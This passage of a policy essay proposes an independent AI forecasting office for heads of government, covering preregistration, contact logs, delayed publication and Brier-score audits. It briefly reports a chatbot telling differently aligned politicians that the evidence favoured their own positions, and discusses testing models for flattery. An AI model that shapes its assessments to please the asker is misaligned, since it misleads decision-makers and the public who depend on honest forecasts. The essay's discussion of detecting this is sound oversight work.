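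The office should also buy models from several companies. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, proposes a suite of government and industry models, trained on data at different levels of secrecy, to help analysts. If an office averages four models and one company softens its forecasts by 20 points to please the government, the average moves by only 5 points. But the office must fix the averaging formula in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change combines independent models by consensus instead, and according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), this has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates of risk.

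### Evidence, wording and the number of runs

The office would have a legal right to government data. It would search the files of ministries and intelligence agencies itself instead of relying on requests, because it can't request a report that it doesn't know exists.

Before running the model, the office would register its plan with an outside body such as the state auditor, listing the question, the evidence, the exact model version, the full instructions and the number of runs. Vaccaro's form asks for most of this, along with a limit on retries and an account of any trial runs. To show why the form is needed, Vaccaro tried 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, AI models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

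The number of runs matters less for good models than the earlier example of repeated asking might suggest, because that example assumed that a model's answers vary by 10 percentage points. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), repeated AI forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed typically varied by only about 2 points. With that much variation, picking the highest of 20 runs would turn 30% into about 34%, not 49%. Weaker systems are less stable. In the same tests, about a fifth of a DeepSeek model's forecasts jumped between 0 and 100%. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small model's forecasts differed by an average of 6 points between two identical attempts, even though each forecast was already the median of five.

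The wording of the questions is probably a bigger danger. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes a test with two invented emails about AI regulation, one from a centre-left German politician's office and one from a centre-right politician's. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, with medium confidence each time. The emails also described opposite worries, so the politicians' names may not have caused the difference. Similar changes had no such effect in some other tests. Still, the forecasting office should write its own questions and leave out who is asking and what they hope to hear.

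Someone could also keep adjusting the instructions until the answers suited the leader. For a similar problem in research, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers register their procedure and then run it on the next suitable model to be released, so that nobody can tune the procedure to that model beforehand. In two sets of tests where the true answer was known, this would have stopped about 73% of the manipulated results.

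A prime minister can't wait for the next model before deciding, but the office could later rerun some old questions on each new model, using the original instructions. If the forecasts suddenly became much gloomier, the board would have a reason to look at how those instructions came about. The comparison works only for questions that are still open, since a newer model may have been trained on the outcomes of the others.

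### The leader's reply and the release date

The office would automatically log every message to or from the leader's staff, who could correct facts or add evidence, but only in writing. The office would have to keep these logs itself because the AI supplier may have no copy. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data.

The leader would then have to reply before acting. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* cites research showing that policymakers often ignore predictions, and British governments have answered the OBR's long-term warnings with a few superficial pages. A short form would be harder to pad. The leader would enter their own probability of success, the likely consequences of failure and a date for reviewing the decision. A leader who thinks the office's forecast is too pessimistic could enter a higher probability, such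 as 60%, and the auditor would score that too.

Numerical probabilities also prevent misunderstandings. In 1961 American military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

When the leader announces the decision, the office would publish the forecast and the reply on a website that the leader's staff don't control. If the matter is secret, the office would send them to a legislative committee and publish them on a later date set by law. The US central bank already releases its staff's economic forecasts after five years "by rule", according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*. An automatic date is safer than a review because nobody has to choose to release something embarrassing. The committee, but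 not the leader, could vote for a longer delay if publication would still put someone in danger.

### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose a prime minister wants to ban imports from a neighbouring country until it reopens a shared river to cargo ships.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | An official drafts the order. Sanctions are on the legal list, so the draft goes to the office |
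| Tuesday | The office registers two questions: will the river reopen within six months with the ban, and will it reopen without the ban? It commits to averaging 20 runs of each |
| Wednesday | The foreign ministry sends two encouraging intelligence reports. The office searches the files and finds two discouraging ones |
| Thursday | The averages are 30% with the ban and 20% without it |
| Friday | An aide asks for another attempt |
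| Monday | The prime minister receives the results, replies and announces the ban |

If each report changes the odds by a factor of two, as in the earlier example about selective evidence, the ministry's two reports alone would have produced a forecast of 63%. The forecast without the ban is also useful, because it serves as a baseline, as in a costing. A prime minister who saw only the 30% forecast might attribute all 30 points to the ban, which adds only 10.

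The aide who phones on Friday thinks the model has overlooked an election in the neighbouring country. The office logs the call, asks for the evidence in writing and registers another 20 runs that include it. The new averages are 32% and 22%, and the prime minister receives both sets. The office could use the aide's reasonable point without letting the aide choose a single run, such as the one from Thursday that came out at 49%.

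In the reply, the prime minister estimates a 40% chance of success, says the ban costs little enough to be worth trying, and promises to lift it after six months if it fails. The office publishes all this with the announcement, except for the intelligence reports, which go to the committee and are published five years later.

Six months later the river is still closed. A plan with a 32% chance of success fails about two times in three, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecast was good or that the prime minister was wrong to try. The auditor can judge the office only by combining this result with many others.

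### How scoring exposes distortion

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error described earlier, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. For the river, the office's 32% scores about 0.10, which is better than the 0.24 the 49% run would have scored.

Now suppose the office forecasts 100 similar plans, of which 30 succeed:

| Forecast for every plan | Score for each success | Score for each failure | Average |
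|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.210 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.213 |
| 49% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.246 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

A forecaster who always gives 49% scores hardly better than one who always gives 50%. The forecaster might always give 49% because an aide keeps choosing the best of 20 runs.

The Brier score doesn't show whether the errors were optimistic, so the auditor should also compare the average forecast with the share of plans that succeeded. If every plan had a 49% chance, 30 or fewer out of 100 would succeed about once in 10,000 times. Smaller distortions are much harder to detect. If every plan had a 35% chance, 30 or fewer would succeed about one time in six, so an auditor would need several hundred forecasts to detect five points of optimism.

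A careful cheat would distort only the forecasts that the leader cares about. If ten forecasts rose to 49% and the other 90 stayed at 30%, the average would be just 31.9%. The auditor can use the contact log to identify the forecasts that the leader's staff tried to influence, and score them separately.

Auditors can score secret forecasts too. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked more than 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts made over about six years and found that the probabilities matched events well. Yet Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

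Scores mean little without a suitable comparison, since some questions are easier than others. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) made a similar objection in *Judging political judgment* to comparing the Canadian analysts with experts in earlier research. One fair comparison is the score from always forecasting the usual success rate for that type of question. In the cancer-trial tests, where lower is better, that score was 0.193. The DeepSeek model scored 0.223, which was worse than that but better than always answering 50%. Three other models scored between 0.101 and 0.130.

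All the models in those tests were also too pessimistic. Their average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. Nobody had a political reason to make the models pessimistic, so a bias in an office's scores is a reason for someone outside the office to examine the register and the log, but not proof of interference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this kind of independent validation for influential models of AI progress.

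### Where the comparison with budgets breaks down

Secrecy weakens the protection but doesn't remove it. Legislators who read a secret forecast can question the leader in private but can't tell voters, and they may not want to question the leader if the leader's party controls the committee. Releasing the forecast five years later can't change the decision, though the prospect may worry a leader who cares about reputation. A leader could most easily abuse secrecy by classifying every unwelcome forecast, so the committee needs the power to overrule the leader on what is secret.

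Scoring fails for rare events because catching even a 19-point bias takes about 50 similar plans, and a president may order the capture of a foreign ruler only once. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) warns that past frequencies help least on some of the questions that matter most, and urges developers to publish where their systems perform badly. The register, the log and the right to data still work for rare events, so the overall protection is weaker but does not disappear.

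The office can also test for flattery before outcomes are known. *BASIL* (2025) compares the probabilities a model gives when nobody states an opinion, when a third party does and when the user does. If the user's opinion shifts the answer more than a third party's, the answer is probably flattery. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use a theoretical model to show that a tester can work out how far AI advice follows the facts by separately varying what users want and what they already believe. Human forecasters could answer a sample of the same questions as another check. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* proposed a crowd forecasting programme for the US director of national intelligence, although the programme would then be under the president's control.

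The office would also have less protection than a fiscal council because no bond market would react when a leader ignored its forecasts. The British government's borrowing costs jumped within days of the 2022 mini-budget. A prediction market may give a probability that a raid will fail, but the leader doesn't depend on that market for money. The pressure has to come from legislators, allies and the press, who are slower and easier to ignore. Forethought argues that forecasting tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. Wide access would help here, because a leader would find it harder to dismiss the office's forecast as eccentric if newspapers could produce a similar one.

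A private chatbot is a more serious problem, because no law can control what a leader reads or believes. Even Kwarteng needed Treasury officials to prepare his costings in 2022, but a leader can use a chatbot without involving officials, and it costs almost nothing. Disclosure rules are also easy to get round. AlgorithmWatch reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When the group requested his prompts under freedom-of-information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

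So the protection can't make the leader rely on the office. It can still give the leader an honest forecast and put it on record, though less effectively, because the office must forecast whether or not the leader asks. The office could also compete with the chatbot by offering quick, confidential forecasts of early ideas, as the CBO does for members of Congress, and publishing them only if the leader goes ahead.

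In a state with no independent legislature or press, the protection fails completely, because somebody whom the leader can't remove has to appoint the head, read the log and notice when a forecast is missing. The United Arab Emirates has announced an AI adviser for its cabinet, but its national legislature is only advisory. An autocrat has a selfish reason to want accurate forecasts, and could order a private unit to register and score them. That might catch honest mistakes, but frightened officials would still choose the evidence and report the results. If nobody dared to report that a policy had failed, a forecast that correctly predicted the failure would score badly.
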